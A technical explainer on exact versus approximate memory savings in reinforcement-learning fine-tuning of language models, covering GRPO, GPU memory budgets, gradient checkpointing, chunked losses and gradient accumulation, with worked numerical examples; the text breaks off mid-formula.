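# Exact and approximate memory savings in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

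## What a reinforcement-learning step keeps in memory, and what counts as exact

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model answers prompts, a program or another model scores the answers, and training software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use it to improve models at tasks such as mathematics, programming and searching for information. This fine-tuning needs a lot of memory on graphics processors (GPUs). A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes when it only answers questions. Training all its weights in the standard way takes at least 112 gigabytes, and an H100, a common data-center GPU, typically has 80.

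Many techniques can fit such a run into less memory. Some should leave the training unchanged, such as recomputing intermediate results when needed instead of storing them. Others change the training by design, such as training a small add-on while the original weights stay frozen, or storing numbers in fewer bits. The distinction matters to anyone who tests an idea on one small GPU and wants to know whether the result would hold without the memory limit. It is also hard to draw, because a technique can keep the update formula the same and still change the final model.

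### One step of GRPO

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and software draws the next token from those probabilities. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule for choosing tokens, and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights.

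Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for updating a policy. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, or weights. For each question $q$, the current policy writes a group of $G$ responses, or rollouts, $o_1,\dots,o_G$. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. Most current systems generate these responses with a separate sampling engine built for fast text generation, such as vLLM.

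A reward model or a simple checking program then gives each response a reward $r_i$. GRPO turns rewards into advantages by comparing each response with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a group has four responses, one correct (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If all four responses are correct or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

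The training engine, a second piece of software, now runs the finished responses back through the model and computes the probability of every token in them. It can handle all positions in one pass, since the text already exists. The probabilities enter the objective, which the update is supposed to increase:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\frac{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta D_{i,t}}{G\,n_i}$$

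$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_{i,t}(\theta)}{p_{i,t}(\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

$n_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $p_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t$ of that response, given the question and the preceding tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the sample. The clip operation limits this ratio to a range, e.g. 0.8 to 1.2 when $\varepsilon=0.2$. Once a token in a good response has become more than 1.2 times as probable as before, the clipped term is constant and contributes no gradient for that token. The last term penalizes distance from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. For each token, $D_{i,t}=x-\log x-1$, where $x=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. This is zero when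 the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise.

Many runs simplify this by making only one update per batch of responses. The DeepSeek team did so, and it is the default in Hugging Face's TRL library, according to its *GRPO Trainer* documentation. At that update, $\theta$ equals $\theta_{\text{old}}$, so every ratio is 1, clipping has no effect, and the gradient of $\rho_{i,t}A_i$ is $A_i$ times the gradient of the token's log-probability. This training is on-policy, meaning that the samples come from the policy being updated. A second update on the same responses would be off-policy, because the first would already have changed the policy. TRL also sets $\beta$ to zero by default, so no reference model is needed.

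TRL also departs from the original formula by dividing the sum by the total number of tokens in all responses, where DeepSeek divided by each response's own length. A token in a 1,000-token response therefore has the same weight as one in a 100-token response under TRL's rule, but a tenth of the weight under DeepSeek's. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting standards in agent research, collects evidence that such defaults differ silently between TRL and two other libraries, verl and OpenRLHF. Because "trained with GRPO" can describe different procedures, anyone who asks whether a memory saving changed a run first has to specify the version of GRPO.

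A backward pass through the network then yields the gradient $g$ of the loss $-J$, one number per weight. Adam, the standard optimizer, doesn't apply $g$ directly. It keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of its square:

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{m/(1-\beta_1^{k})}{\sqrt{v/(1-\beta_2^{k})}+\delta}$$

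The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are commonly 0.9 and 0.999, $k$ counts the updates so far, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division makes the step size mostly independent of the gradient's size. On the first update, the fraction reduces to $g/|g|$ (ignoring $\delta$), so each weight moves up or down by $\eta$, depending only on the sign of $g$. DeepSeek used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

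### The memory budget

How many bytes all this takes depends on the number format. FP32 uses 4 bytes per number and keeps about seven decimal digits. BF16 and FP16 use 2 bytes. BF16 covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32 but keeps only two to three digits, while FP16 keeps about three and overflows above 65,504. Training software usually does the forward and backward passes in a 16-bit format, for speed, and applies Adam's updates to a separate FP32 copy of the weights, called the master weights. Without this copy, small updates could be lost to rounding. Near 0.02, for example, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a BF16 weight of that size that changes by a millionth rounds back to its old value.

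Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, set out the accounting that engineers still use, which totals 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weights, 2 for the gradients, 4 for the master weights and 4 for each of Adam's two averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB. In their example, GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights take 3 GB, while the full set takes 24 GB. Some set-ups divide the same total differently. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) assumes FP32 weights and gradients with no separate 16-bit copy (4 + 4 + 8 bytes).

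| Item | Size for 7 billion parameters | What reduces it or moves it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 weights | 14 GB | quantized weights, offloading |
| BF16 gradients | 14 GB | low-rank adapters, offloading, updating during the backward pass |
| FP32 master weights | 28 GB | low-rank adapters, offloading, purely 16-bit training |
| Adam's two averages | 56 GB | low-rank adapters, offloading, compressed states, simpler optimizers |
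| Reference model in BF16, if $\beta>0$ | 14 GB | dropping the penalty, offloading, quantized weights |
| Sampling engine's own BF16 copy | 14 GB | sharing one copy, offloading, quantized weights |
| Activations | about 3.2 GB per 1,024 tokens | checkpointing, smaller micro-batches, offloading, shorter responses |
| Key-value cache | about 0.13 GB per 1,024 tokens | shorter responses, fewer at once, offloading between phases |

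The last two rows are for a model with 32 layers and an internal width of 4,096, and their values grow with the amount of text. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. For a GPT-2-like design, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate 12 × width × layers activation values per token. At 2 bytes each, that is about 3 MB per token here. One DeepSeek-sized group of 64 full-length responses would take about 206 GB if the GPU processed it all at once, nearly twice the 112 GB above. In practice, the software processes a few responses at a time (a micro-batch) and adds up the gradients.

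During generation, the key-value cache stores what the model's attention layers have computed for earlier tokens, so they don't have to recompute it for each new one. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives its size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × 2 bytes. With 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, the same 64 responses need about 8.6 GB. Older designs with 32 such heads need four times that.

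Each further copy of the policy's weights in BF16 adds 14 GB, and a reward model adds an amount that depends on its size. GRPO avoids the largest addition. PPO, the older algorithm it descends from, trains a second network of similar size to the policy to predict rewards. That network needs its own gradients, master weights and optimizer states, so it can add up to another 112 GB.

These items don't all sit in memory at once, so the sum of the table overstates the need. *RPEG* (2026), a system for scheduling such runs, treats only the 12 bytes of master weights and Adam averages as permanent on a training GPU, and the 16-bit weights, gradients, activations and cache as temporary. The peak has to fit in memory, and it can come at an unexpected stage. In a GRPO run measured for *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), memory reached 137 GiB per GPU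 during sampling but only 100 GiB during the update (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB).

In *Understanding and Alleviating Memory Consumption in RLHF for LLMs*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) profiled two PPO frameworks on small models. In one, gradient checkpointing, which stores fewer activations, did not change the 22.9 GB peak for a GPT-2 model, because the peak occurred in a phase with no backward pass. In the other, with every memory technique turned on, the software held 11.8 GB although the live data never exceeded 5.4 GB. Most of the excess was free memory in fragments too small to reuse. Releasing unused blocks between phases, which does not change any computed value, reduced the memory held to 5.9 GB and added 2% to the running time on average over their tests.

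The best technique depends on which item takes the most memory. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the weights and train small matrices added to them, greatly reduce the fixed memory but barely reduce the activations. For a 4.7-billion-parameter model, *Cooperative Coevolution* puts the fixed part at 69 GiB for full training and 19 GiB with LoRA, plus about 3 GiB per 1,024 tokens in both cases. At a context of 128,000 tokens, the totals are 453 and 403 GiB, a saving of 11%. These figures are calculated, not measured, and they leave out checkpointing, which would shrink the part that grows with length. Gradient accumulation shrinks the activations but leaves the fixed 112 GB unchanged.

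Some savings also exclude each other. *Memory Optimization Overview*, Mohammadi's guide to the torchtune library, describes updating each weight during the backward pass as soon as its gradient is ready, so the software never holds the full set of gradients. This cannot be combined with gradient accumulation, which needs the gradients to persist from one micro-batch to the next. Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed dividing the weights, gradients and optimizer states among several GPUs. For 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, this reduces the memory these take on each GPU from 120 GB to 1.9 GB.

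### Three questions behind the word "exact"

The reference run is the run one would do with unlimited memory. Someone who calls a memory saving exact may be answering any of three questions about how the actual run compares with the reference run.

A memory-saving method is exact if, in real-number arithmetic (with unlimited digits), it produces the same new weights as the original method would from the same weights, optimizer states and responses. Otherwise it is approximate. Most published assurances of exactness use this sense. Rajbhandari and colleagues write that their optimizations "do not change the model optimization method", and contrast them with optimizers that save memory by keeping coarser statistics. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* describes a loss computed in chunks, for supervised training, as "Same math".

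One test of whether a memory saving is exact is whether the stored bits stay the same. Computers round after nearly every operation, so two formulas that are equal on paper can give different results. In BF16, for example, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because the format can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, and each addition rounds back to 256. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Copying a number to CPU memory and back preserves every bit, but splitting a sum into parts generally doesn't. Small differences can also grow. Adam's first update depends only on the sign of the gradient, so a rounding error that turns a tiny positive gradient into a tiny negative one can move the weight a full step in the opposite direction.

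The procedure is the same only if the number of prompts per batch, the group size, the maximum response length, the number of times the run reuses each response, and the number of steps all stay the same. Changing any of these because memory or time runs short is a forced schedule change. Such changes are easy to miss because they look like ordinary settings. For example, Hugging Face's memory guide lists truncating long sequences alongside gradient checkpointing and offloading, although the truncated tokens contribute nothing to training.

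An invented example shows how a method can be exact in one sense but not in others. A laboratory plans a run with 64 responses per update, but they don't fit in memory. It processes them eight at a time, adds up the eight partial gradients with the correct weights, and then lets Adam make one update. The method is exact because this is the same update in real-number arithmetic. The bits differ because the additions happen in a different order. Each step also takes 75 seconds instead of 60. The laboratory has the GPU for 50 hours, so it can run 2,400 steps instead of 3,000. Because it lowers the learning rate linearly to zero over the whole run, the change in length also changes the learning rate at each step after the start. At step 1,200, the learning rate is 50% of its initial value, whereas in the 3,000-step run it would have been 60%.

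The accumulation didn't cause the shorter run, which another 12.5 hours of GPU time would have avoided. That is a good reason to judge the method and the schedule separately. But exact gradients don't make the final model comparable to someone else's 3,000-step model. Conversely, an 8-bit optimizer can run for all 3,000 steps with every setting unchanged and still make a slightly different update at each step.

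### Why the model's own data make small differences larger

The definition of an exact method requires the same responses, a condition that is hard to apply in reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the training texts exist before the run starts. Two runs that differ by rounding will drift apart, but they still train on the same examples at step 500. In GRPO, the model generates its training examples with its current weights, so this drift can change the examples too.

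To choose a token, the software in effect draws a random number between 0 and 1 and looks up which token's share of that interval it falls into. If rounding shifts a boundary between two tokens from 0.5000 to 0.5001, the choice changes about once in 10,000 draws, even with identical random numbers. If every token had a shift of that size, a 1,000-token response would have a roughly 10% chance of changing, and at least one response in a group of 64 would almost certainly change. Every token after the changed one is chosen based on a different preceding text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) records only the position at which two outputs first differ, since a single flipped token "permanently forks the two sequences".

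Numerical differences can change a model's output even without random sampling. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) had six models always pick the most probable token, once in BF16 and once in FP16, on the same hardware. Depending on the test, 49% to 100% of prompts led to different outputs. Switching formats disturbs the computation more than reordering a sum does, so these rates don't measure the effect of techniques such as gradient accumulation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) helps explain why small errors matter: in reasoning models, the two most probable next tokens often have nearly the same probability, so a rounding error can swap their order.

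A changed token in one response can also change the update for the others in its group. In the earlier example, one of four responses was correct. If a changed token makes one of the wrong responses correct, the mean reward becomes 0.5, and the advantages become 1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. The two remaining wrong responses are unchanged, but the update pushes against them with a weight of −1 instead of −0.58.

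None of this makes the altered run worse. A different response is still a fair sample from nearly the same policy, and a new random seed would have changed far more. If rounding only changes which responses are sampled, it makes sense to test a memory saving by checking whether its results fall within the spread of reference runs with different seeds, because requiring every token to match is too strict.

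Systematic error is more serious. The sampling engine and the training engine load the same weights, but they order and round their operations differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. This training-inference mismatch means that the responses come from one distribution while the gradient is computed for another, which makes a nominally on-policy run slightly off-policy. The training engine commonly computes both probabilities in $\rho_{i,t}$. In that case the ratio starts at exactly 1 however far the sampling engine is off, so GRPO's clipping does not protect against the mismatch. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) make this point in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* about their own set-up, where the mismatch was enough to make training collapse.

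## Gradient checkpointing and other ways to store fewer activations

The backward pass needs activations because the gradient of a weight depends on the number that the weight multiplies. If a layer computes $y=wx$, the derivative of $y$ with respect to $w$ is $x$, so $x$ must be available when the backward pass reaches that layer. Ordinary training stores all these values until then. Gradient checkpointing, also called activation recomputation, stores only some of them and calculates the rest again.

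### How checkpointing works and what it costs

The software divides the network into segments, often one per layer. In the forward pass, it runs each segment normally but keeps only the segment's input. The backward pass starts at the last segment. The software runs that segment forward again from its saved input, this time keeping all the activations, uses them to compute the gradients, and then deletes them. It repeats this for each earlier segment, working back to the first.

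Take the model from the memory table, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and count in units of one layer input (4,096 numbers per token). Each layer produces about 12 units of activations, so ordinary training stores 32 × 12 = 384 units. With one segment per layer, the software stores 32 inputs plus the 12 units of whichever layer it is rerunning, 44 in total. For 64 responses of 1,024 tokens, this reduces the activations from 206 GB to 24 GB. In general, $L$ layers in segments of $k$ layers need about

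$$\frac{L}{k}+12k$$

units. Two layers per segment would need 40 units here, but four would need 56, because the activations of a longer segment take up more room during its rerun.

Checkpointing repeats the forward pass during each update. A backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so this adds about a third to the computation of an update. Sampling takes the same computation as before. *StreamBP* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly smaller increase in time on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, where a sequence of 6,000 tokens took 2.5 seconds instead of 2.0. At 9,000 tokens, the run without checkpointing no longer fit on the 80 GB GPU. For GRPO with groups of eight responses, checkpointing raised the maximum length from 900 tokens to 8,500.

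### Why the gradient stays the same

Write a segment as $y=F(x,w)$, with input $x$ and weights $w$, and call the loss $\ell$. The backward pass computes

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}=\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}$$

Suppose $F$ is a pure function, meaning that its output and all its intermediate values depend only on $x$ and $w$. The rerun uses the saved $x$ and the same $w$ as the original forward pass, since Adam normally changes the weights only after the backward pass. It therefore reproduces every intermediate value, and so both derivative matrices. The incoming gradient for the last segment is also correct, because the loss comes from the original forward pass. The backward pass through that segment then gives the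 correct $\partial\ell/\partial x$, which is the incoming gradient for the segment before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier segment.

So checkpointing is exact. Its results can even be bitwise identical to those without checkpointing, because it doesn't split or reorder any sum. If the GPU performs the same operations in the same order both times, the rerun gives the same bits. All of this requires $F$ to be pure, and some segments that people checkpoint aren't.

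### When the second run differs from the first

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, is the standard example of an operation that can give a different result when rerun. If the rerun draws new random numbers, it zeroes different activations, and the gradient is computed from activations that did not produce the loss. According to PyTorch's *torch.utils.checkpoint* (2025), the manual page for the most common implementation, the software prevents this by saving the state of the random-number generator and restoring it for the rerun. Developers can switch this off to save time. The protection covers only the CPU and one other type of device, and it can fail if the code moves data to a new device inside the segment.

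Any other state that changes between the two calls has the same effect. According to PyTorch's documentation, a changed global variable, for example, can cause an error or "silently incorrect gradients". By default, PyTorch checks that the recomputed tensors (arrays of numbers) have the same shape, number format and device as the originals, but it doesn't compare their values, so wrong values pass if those three properties match.

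PyTorch has a second implementation, called reentrant, which has no such check. A thread on PyTorch's forum, *Checkpoint() doesn't work with use_reentrant=False*, describes a model that ran without errors in reentrant mode but failed in non-reentrant mode because one recomputed tensor had 128 rows where the saved one had 512. The user had not found the cause, so it is unclear whether the gradients computed in reentrant mode were wrong.

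*When Activation Checkpointing Calls a Stateful Quantizer Twice*, a developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, describes a better-documented case in a custom training program that stored some activations in FP8, an 8-bit format. FP8 covers a narrow range, so the program multiplied each tensor by a scale before rounding it. To save time, it used delayed scaling, which sets the scale from the largest values in earlier calls to the quantizer and records the current largest value for later calls. Each call therefore affects the scale for the next one, and checkpointing makes two calls per training step.

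For example, suppose the largest number in the format is 448 and each scale depends only on the previous call. If the largest activation in that call was 4, the scale is now 112. An activation of 8 would become 896, so the quantizer clips it to 448, which decodes to 4. The quantizer also records the 8 and lowers the scale to 56. The rerun uses this new scale, so it encodes the same 8 as 448, which now decodes to 8. The gradient is therefore computed with an activation of 8, although the loss was computed with 4.

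In the developer's program, the overall size of the gradient spiked to between 9.5 and 16.6 million across repeated runs. After the fix it was consistently about 1.05 million, and the recomputed activations matched the originals bit for bit at all ten steps checked. They had also matched before the fix when FP8 was off, so checkpointing alone did not cause the mismatch. The fix also repaired a second bug, in which the program decoded tensors with the next call's scale even without checkpointing, so the figures don't show how much of the error came from the rerun itself.

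The fix was to save the scale at the first call and have the rerun use it without recording anything. In a 4-bit version of the program, this initially made matters worse because all layers shared one scale. The backward pass visits layers in reverse order, so a layer could get a scale set by another layer, and saving it only preserved the wrong value. The program then skipped 18 of 20 optimizer steps. With a separate scale for each layer, it skipped none. This is one developer's account of custom code, and the developer does not claim that PyTorch or NVIDIA's own library has the bug.

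Mixture-of-experts models could fail in a related way, since they contain a discrete choice. In each such layer, a router scores a set of subnetworks, the experts, for every token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives the layer's output as

$$o=\sum_{e\in S} g_e\,E_e(h)$$

where $h$ is the layer's input, $S$ the set of selected experts, $E_e(h)$ the output of expert $e$, and $g_e$ its weight. Backpropagation treats $S$ as fixed. If two experts are nearly tied at the cut-off, a tiny change in the scores can swap them. The rerun would then assign a gradient to an expert that had no part in the loss, and none to the expert it replaced.

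How often this happens in practice is an open question. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that the training and sampling engines can select different experts with the same weights and input, but two passes through one engine should differ much less. *Saving Data for Recomputation*, a manual page for the RoundPipe training library, recommends saving the selected experts in the forward pass and reusing them in the rerun, but it doesn't measure what happens otherwise. Another precaution is to avoid rerunning the whole block, which would repeat the routing. NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation* describes an option that reruns only the experts' activation functions and the normalization layers.

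Some reinforcement-learning systems already fix the selection of experts for a different reason. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes rollout routing replay, in which the training engine uses the experts recorded during sampling but still computes the weights $g_e$ itself. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes combining such replay with checkpointing and with moving activations to CPU memory for an 8-billion-parameter model. If the rerun also uses the recorded selection, its experts cannot differ from those in the first pass. This makes checkpointing safer, but replay also alters the reference run, so the gradient can differ from the one the training engine's own routing would give. *Router Drift Control* analyzes this bias.

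### Side effects in training libraries

Hugging Face turns checkpointing on by default in all TRL trainers, so many people use it without having chosen to. This can slow down generation. According to an answer in the forum thread *Why are gradient_checkpointing and training bound?*, the Transformers library applies checkpointing only in training mode, and then switches off the key-value cache. A program that samples responses in this state has to process all the preceding text again for each new token, so a 1,000-token response involves about 500,000 token positions instead of 1,000. The probabilities are the same in real-number arithmetic, so the main harm is lost time, though GPUs reduce the delay by processing many positions at once. Separate sampling engines such as vLLM avoid the problem because they keep their own cache.

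Frozen weights cause a more serious failure. In reentrant mode, PyTorch computes gradients for a checkpointed segment only if at least one of the segment's inputs needs a gradient. With low-rank adapters, the layer that turns tokens into vectors is usually frozen, so the input to the first segment doesn't need one. The adapters in that segment then get no gradient and don't learn. The segment's output is also marked as not needing a gradient, so the next segment has the same problem. The bug comes from how people combine checkpointing with adapters, not from the mathematics of either. The remedy is to mark the first input as needing a gradient, or to use the non-reentrant mode, which PyTorch recommends.

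### Splitting the loss and the sequence

Checkpointing the layers still leaves one large item in memory, the logits. These are the scores a model computes for every vocabulary entry at every position and then converts to probabilities. Qwen3 models have about 151,000 entries, so the logits for 8,192 tokens take 5 GB in FP32, and their gradient takes another 5 GB. Luo and colleagues profiled Qwen3-4B at this length with checkpointing on. Memory use peaked at the end of the forward pass, when the logits, their gradient and the saved layer inputs together took about 14 GB, nearly as much as the 16 GB of weights and weight gradients.

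A chunked loss avoids holding all the logits in memory at once. The software computes the logits for, say, 100 tokens, computes the gradient of those tokens' loss, adds it to a running total, and deletes the logits before moving on. In GRPO, each token's term depends only on the logits at its own position and on fixed quantities such as the advantage, so the chunks' gradients add up to the full gradient, provided that every chunk uses the same divisor as the full loss. For supervised training, Hugging Face reports about 30% less peak memory on one GPU and up to 50% less on four, at roughly the same speed. This option exists only in TRL's supervised trainer, and it doesn't work with low-rank adapters.

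The loss can also be a nonlinear function of a sum over tokens, as in direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Luo and colleagues accumulate the sum and its gradient chunk by chunk, then multiply the gradient once by the derivative of that function.

StreamBP also splits the work inside each layer. During the rerun, it keeps the layer's keys and values for the whole sequence but computes the other activations one chunk at a time. For GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the maximum length from 8,500 tokens to 18,200. It was also faster than plain checkpointing on long sequences (21.2 seconds against 24.3 at 24,000 tokens), because it doesn't compute attention scores between a token and later tokens, which the model never uses.

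StreamBP is mathematically exact, but its gradients are not bitwise identical to those of ordinary backpropagation because splitting a sum changes the rounding. Luo and colleagues used ordinary FP32 backpropagation as the baseline and found that StreamBP's FP32 gradients differed from it by 0.04% on average. In the transformer layers, the BF16 gradients differed from the same baseline by 6.63% with ordinary backpropagation and 6.59% with StreamBP, so chunking adds no visible error to what BF16 already causes. Luo and colleagues also state that the two BF16 gradients differ from each other by at most 0.04%. This does not follow, because two gradients can be equally far from a baseline and still differ from each other by several percent.

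### Reusing keys and values from sampling

A more radical split runs one chunk through the entire network before starting the next, so activations take a constant amount of memory. *Out of the Memory Barrier* (2026) explains that the chunks' keys and values, and their gradients, then become the bottleneck. In reinforcement learning, sampling has already computed the keys and values. *MetroRLHF*, a workshop paper by Cui and Cheng from Microsoft Research, proposes keeping them for training. The method starts with the last block of tokens, which can attend to the stored keys and values of all earlier text, and works back to the first. Cui and Cheng write that this "matches the exact behavior of conventional full-sequence RLHF" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback).

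Whether that is true depends on how the software handles the gradient at the stored values, which depend on the weights. Suppose an earlier token has the stored value $c=2w$, and the loss at a later token is $wc$. The loss is then $2w^2$, and its derivative at $w=3$ is $4w=12$. Software that treats $c$ as the constant 6 would compute a derivative of 6, half the correct value.

Cui and Cheng avoid this error with an accumulator. When the software processes a late block, it also computes the gradient with respect to the stored keys and values, and adds it to a running total for each earlier position. In the example, this gradient is $w=3$. When the earlier block's turn comes, the software computes its keys and values afresh and feeds the total into the backward pass. There it multiplies the 3 by $dc/dw=2$, which supplies the missing 6. In symbols, let $C_b$ be the keys and values of block $b$,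 $\ell_b$ its own loss, and $G_b$ the accumulated gradient with respect to $C_b$. Then

$$\frac{d\ell}{dw}=\sum_b\left[\frac{\partial \ell_b}{\partial w}+\Big(\frac{\partial C_b}{\partial w}\Big)^{\top}G_b\right]$$

where the partial derivatives hold the keys and values of earlier blocks fixed. Because the software works from back to front, $G_b$ is complete by the time it reaches block $b$. This is the full chain rule, so the design is exact for one on-policy update.

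Reusing the sampling engine's cache in training stops being exact if the run makes a second update on the same responses, because the cached values were computed with the old weights. It would also be inexact if the engine compressed its cache, and even an uncompressed cache carries the engine's rounding errors into training.

Cui and Cheng describe an optional shortcut that looks doubtful. In models where each token attends only to the previous 1,024 tokens, they skip blocks of question text that they expect to contribute no gradient. Their formula for the saving matches a run that processes all the answer blocks and only one question block. But the 1,024-token limit applies per layer. A question token that influences the answer was itself influenced, one layer down, by tokens up to 1,024 positions further back, so over many layers the gradient reaches much further than one block. The formula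 also conflicts with the pseudocode, which, taken literally, would process all the question blocks.

The experiments don't answer this question, because Cui and Cheng report only memory and time. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model at 32,000 tokens, blocks of 1,000 tokens reduced peak memory from 72.3 to 12.2 GiB but nearly doubled the training time, from 2.5 to 4.8 seconds. Blocks of 16,000 tokens needed 48.4 GiB and almost no extra time. A comparison of gradients like the one for StreamBP would show whether the software computes the gradients that the algebra predicts.

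### Backward passes that are approximate by design

Other methods save memory by approximating the gradient. One group stores activations in fewer bits and converts them back for the backward pass. *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the derivative of the activation function. Many transformers use GELU or SiLU, smooth functions whose derivatives require the full 16-bit input. The method replaces the derivative with a step function that has four levels, so it needs only 2 bits per value to record the level. It keeps the original function in the forward pass, so the model's outputs at any given weights are unchanged and only the direction of the update is slightly wrong. The step function is the derivative of a piecewise linear function, and the gradient error shrinks as that function gets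 closer to the original. But the convergence guarantee contains a term proportional to the square of this error, and longer training doesn't remove that term.

Combined with a technique that lets neighboring layers share stored values, this approximation reduced memory from 3,827 to 2,717 MiB when fine-tuning an image model with low-rank adapters, with no loss of speed. Checkpointing, which is exact, needed only 1,252 MiB but processed 20% fewer images per second, so the approximation's advantage over checkpointing in this test was speed, not memory.

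*Backward-Friendly Optimization* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes GradLite, which compresses the error signal in the backward pass to a few dimensions. It keeps a running total of what the compression loses and adds it to later updates. On a supervised fine-tuning task, GradLite used 38.7 GB of memory, compared with 65.4 GB for checkpointing, and scored slightly higher on a school mathematics test (75.3% against 74.8%). When the lost information was not added back, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 66.8% to 61.3%, below the base model's 62.4% before fine-tuning.

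The correction is also the weak point of the method as published. Calculating what the compression lost requires the exact gradient, which GradLite is supposed to avoid computing. The algorithm calls for an estimate but doesn't specify how to get one. The formula also never subtracts a correction after applying it, so an error from the first step would enter every later update. The tests were all supervised, so they don't show how the method performs in GRPO, where a biased update would also affect the responses the model generates next.

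## Gradient accumulation

While checkpointing stores fewer activations per token, gradient accumulation limits how many tokens the GPU processes at once. It adds up the gradients of successive micro-batches, and Adam updates the weights only after the last one. For the 64 responses of 1,024 tokens used earlier, processing eight at a time reduces activation memory from 206 GB to 26 GB, or from 24 GB to 3 GB with checkpointing.

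### Why the parts add up to the whole

Suppose that $N$ tokens in the full batch count toward the loss, and that token $t$ has the loss $\ell_t$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so for any split into micro-batches $B_1,\dots,B_K$,

$$\nabla\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ell_t\right)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t\in B_k}\nabla \ell_t\right)$$

Each term on the right needs only one micro-batch in memory. Gradient accumulation is therefore exact.

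The identity holds only if the loss of every micro-batch is divided by $N$, the count for the full batch, and the weights don't change until the last micro-batch is done. A token's loss also must not depend on which other examples share its micro-batch. In GRPO, the advantage compares a response with its whole group, so the software has to compute advantages before it splits the group. If it computed them inside micro-batches of one response, each response's reward would equal the group mean, its advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing.

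Gradient clipping also has to come after the gradients from all micro-batches have been combined. Many runs limit the length of the gradient vector to a threshold $c$ by replacing $g$ with $g\cdot\min(1,\,c/\lVert g\rVert)$. For example, if the threshold is 1 and two micro-batches contribute 3 and −2.5 to the gradient of a single weight, the full gradient is 0.5 and needs no clipping. Clipping each contribution first gives 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the weight doesn't change. *MetaOPD* (2026), a method for training a student model on its own responses, sums the loss over all micro-batches and GPUs, divides once by the token count of the 32-example batch, and then clips the combined gradient.

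Running an Adam update after every micro-batch is not equivalent to accumulating the gradients and updating once. If two micro-batches have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, their mean is 0, so accumulation adds a 0 to Adam's running average of squared gradients. Separate updates add a 1 twice, and the second gradient is computed after the first update has changed the weights. *Sonar-MoE* (2026) makes this point about its own method, which saves gradient memory in mixture-of-experts models by updating the experts during the backward pass. The method also can't clip by the norm of the full gradient, because the expert gradients no longer exist when the pass ends.

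The running total of gradients takes up the 14 GB listed in the memory table, or 28 GB if the software keeps it in FP32. Ordinary training also produces a full set of gradients, but they fill memory while the backward pass is freeing activations. With accumulation, the total is already in memory when the second micro-batch's activations reach their peak, so splitting a batch in two can save less than half of the activation memory. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* recommends using a smaller batch instead of accumulating gradients, unless the training runs several copies of the model on several devices.

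### What goes wrong with a mean of means

Loss functions in training libraries commonly return the mean over the tokens they receive. If each micro-batch takes its own mean and the software then averages these means, the result is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{t\in B_k}\ell_t$$

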